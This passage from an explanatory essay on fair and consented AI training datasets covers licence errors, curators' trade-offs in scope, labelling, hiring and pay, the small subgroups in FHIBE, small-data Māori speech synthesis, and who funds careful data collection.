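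An open licence shows even less about care. As with the photographs in YFCC100M, nobody may have asked the people whom an openly licensed text describes, and its author may not have expected a language model to learn from it. Licence labels can also be wrong. *The Data We Don't See* (Noh, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets that found wrong licences in over half of cases and missing information in more than 70%. A work can lose its original restrictions as people copy it from one dataset to the next, which some people call "license laundering".

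### What curators have to give up

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Dora Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 curators between November 2023 and March 2024, who had each made at least one dataset meant to be fair. The curators talked about fairness in a dataset's composition (who and what is in the data), the process of making it (including fair pay and credit for the work), and its release (whether the data is open and its makers are transparent about it). A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on another. Te Hiku, for example, limits access to its recordings because it takes its obligations to contributors seriously, so its dataset would do better on process than on release.

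Scope was one of the first trade-offs curators faced. One curator wanted small datasets for specific uses, because South Asia is too varied for a single dataset to work everywhere. Another doubted that anyone would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Some decided to make test sets, which can be smaller than training sets.

Curators also compromised on categories. Finer categories were fairer in principle, but each needed enough examples and took more time. One curator used "Asia" as a single category despite knowing that it hid many differences. Others kept the two genders used in existing medical records, although they thought this left people out.

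One curator spent two years collecting data by hand because the source did not allow scraping or had no software interface for downloads. "I was downloading, like clicking and clicking," the curator said. Collecting by hand respected the source's rules, but it did not give the people in the data any more say.

Hiring was difficult even when teams had money. One team struggled to find medical experts to label X-rays and similar images while offering $75 to $100 an hour. A curator who wanted annotators with varied backgrounds found that some countries may forbid employers to ask about a person's background. Teams that wanted pictures from remote regions might first have to supply smartphones.

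Many teams hired workers through vendors, which could refuse to say who the workers were or what they earned. One curator thought the pay was fair for each country but could not get the exact figures. Sony's team had more leverage. It required vendors to report their minimum rates and compared those rates with official wage data.

Reviewers could also penalise careful work. Some treated low agreement between annotators as a sign of poor data, even when the curators had deliberately kept the annotators' differing opinions. Others expected a comparison with a similar dataset, which is impossible for the first dataset of its kind. Conferences could change these expectations with very little effort.

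The interviews cover mainly North America and Europe, and Sony funded the study. Everyone who took part already cared about fairness, so the interviews are a poor guide to typical dataset makers. But this makes the obstacles participants reported more convincing, since indifference can't explain them.

### Whether careful datasets are large enough, and whether anyone uses them

A small dataset is often enough for testing, but less so for studying small groups. The people in FHIBE fall into 1,234 combinations of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine pictures per combination. In a group with nine pictures, one mistake changes a model's accuracy by 11 percentage points. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they left out any with fewer than ten people.

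Small datasets can also be enough to train a model for one narrow task. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that researchers in New Zealand made a usable synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of good recordings, although developers usually recommend hundreds of hours. The researchers gave the model pronunciation rules, so it had less to learn from the recordings.

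*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives the example of FACES, a set of photographs of facial expressions small enough for its makers to get informed consent from everyone pictured. General-purpose models need far more data, and no dataset built by asking each person for permission has come close to the trillions of tokens in the Common Pile or Dolma 3. A developer can train a model on broad data first and add carefully collected data later, an approach the GeoDE results support, but people who object to being in the original scrape would still be in it.

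Good datasets may also go unused. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (March 2026) tests for bias on FACET and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs from the web, and describes both as widely used. FHIBE had been out for only four months, so this one paper isn't evidence that researchers are ignoring it. But it is an example of how older datasets stay in use because researchers need to compare their results with those of earlier papers, which used the older data.

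### Who pays and who does the work

FHIBE needed a company like Sony, and Institutional Books relied on Harvard's collection and Google's scanners. If careful datasets are this expensive, rich institutions will decide which ones get made. Jo and Gebru propose consortia, in which many organisations share the costs and the data. Libraries had formed more than 170 consortia by 2003, which gave small members access to resources they could never have bought alone. But consortia also brought bureaucracy and gave members that paid more a chance to dominate. Companies also have a reason to stay out, because their data may be worth more to them if competitors don't have it.

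When a project has little money, the work tends to fall on the community. Masakhane's evaluators were volunteers. At Te Hiku, two or three language specialists review each new model before its release. Few people have their expertise in Māori, and these specialists could otherwise be teaching or broadcasting. English speakers can get a working speech recogniser without this effort. Scraping requires no work from a community, but the community then has no say in what a developer makes from its words.

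Paying people is the obvious remedy, and participants should get more than thanks when a company profits from their work. Sony's experience suggests that paying people also requires checks against fraud, which add to the cost. Te Hiku's contributors get a different return. They keep their recordings, and the station that collected them answers to the region's five tribes and can refuse to release a model that gets their speech wrong.
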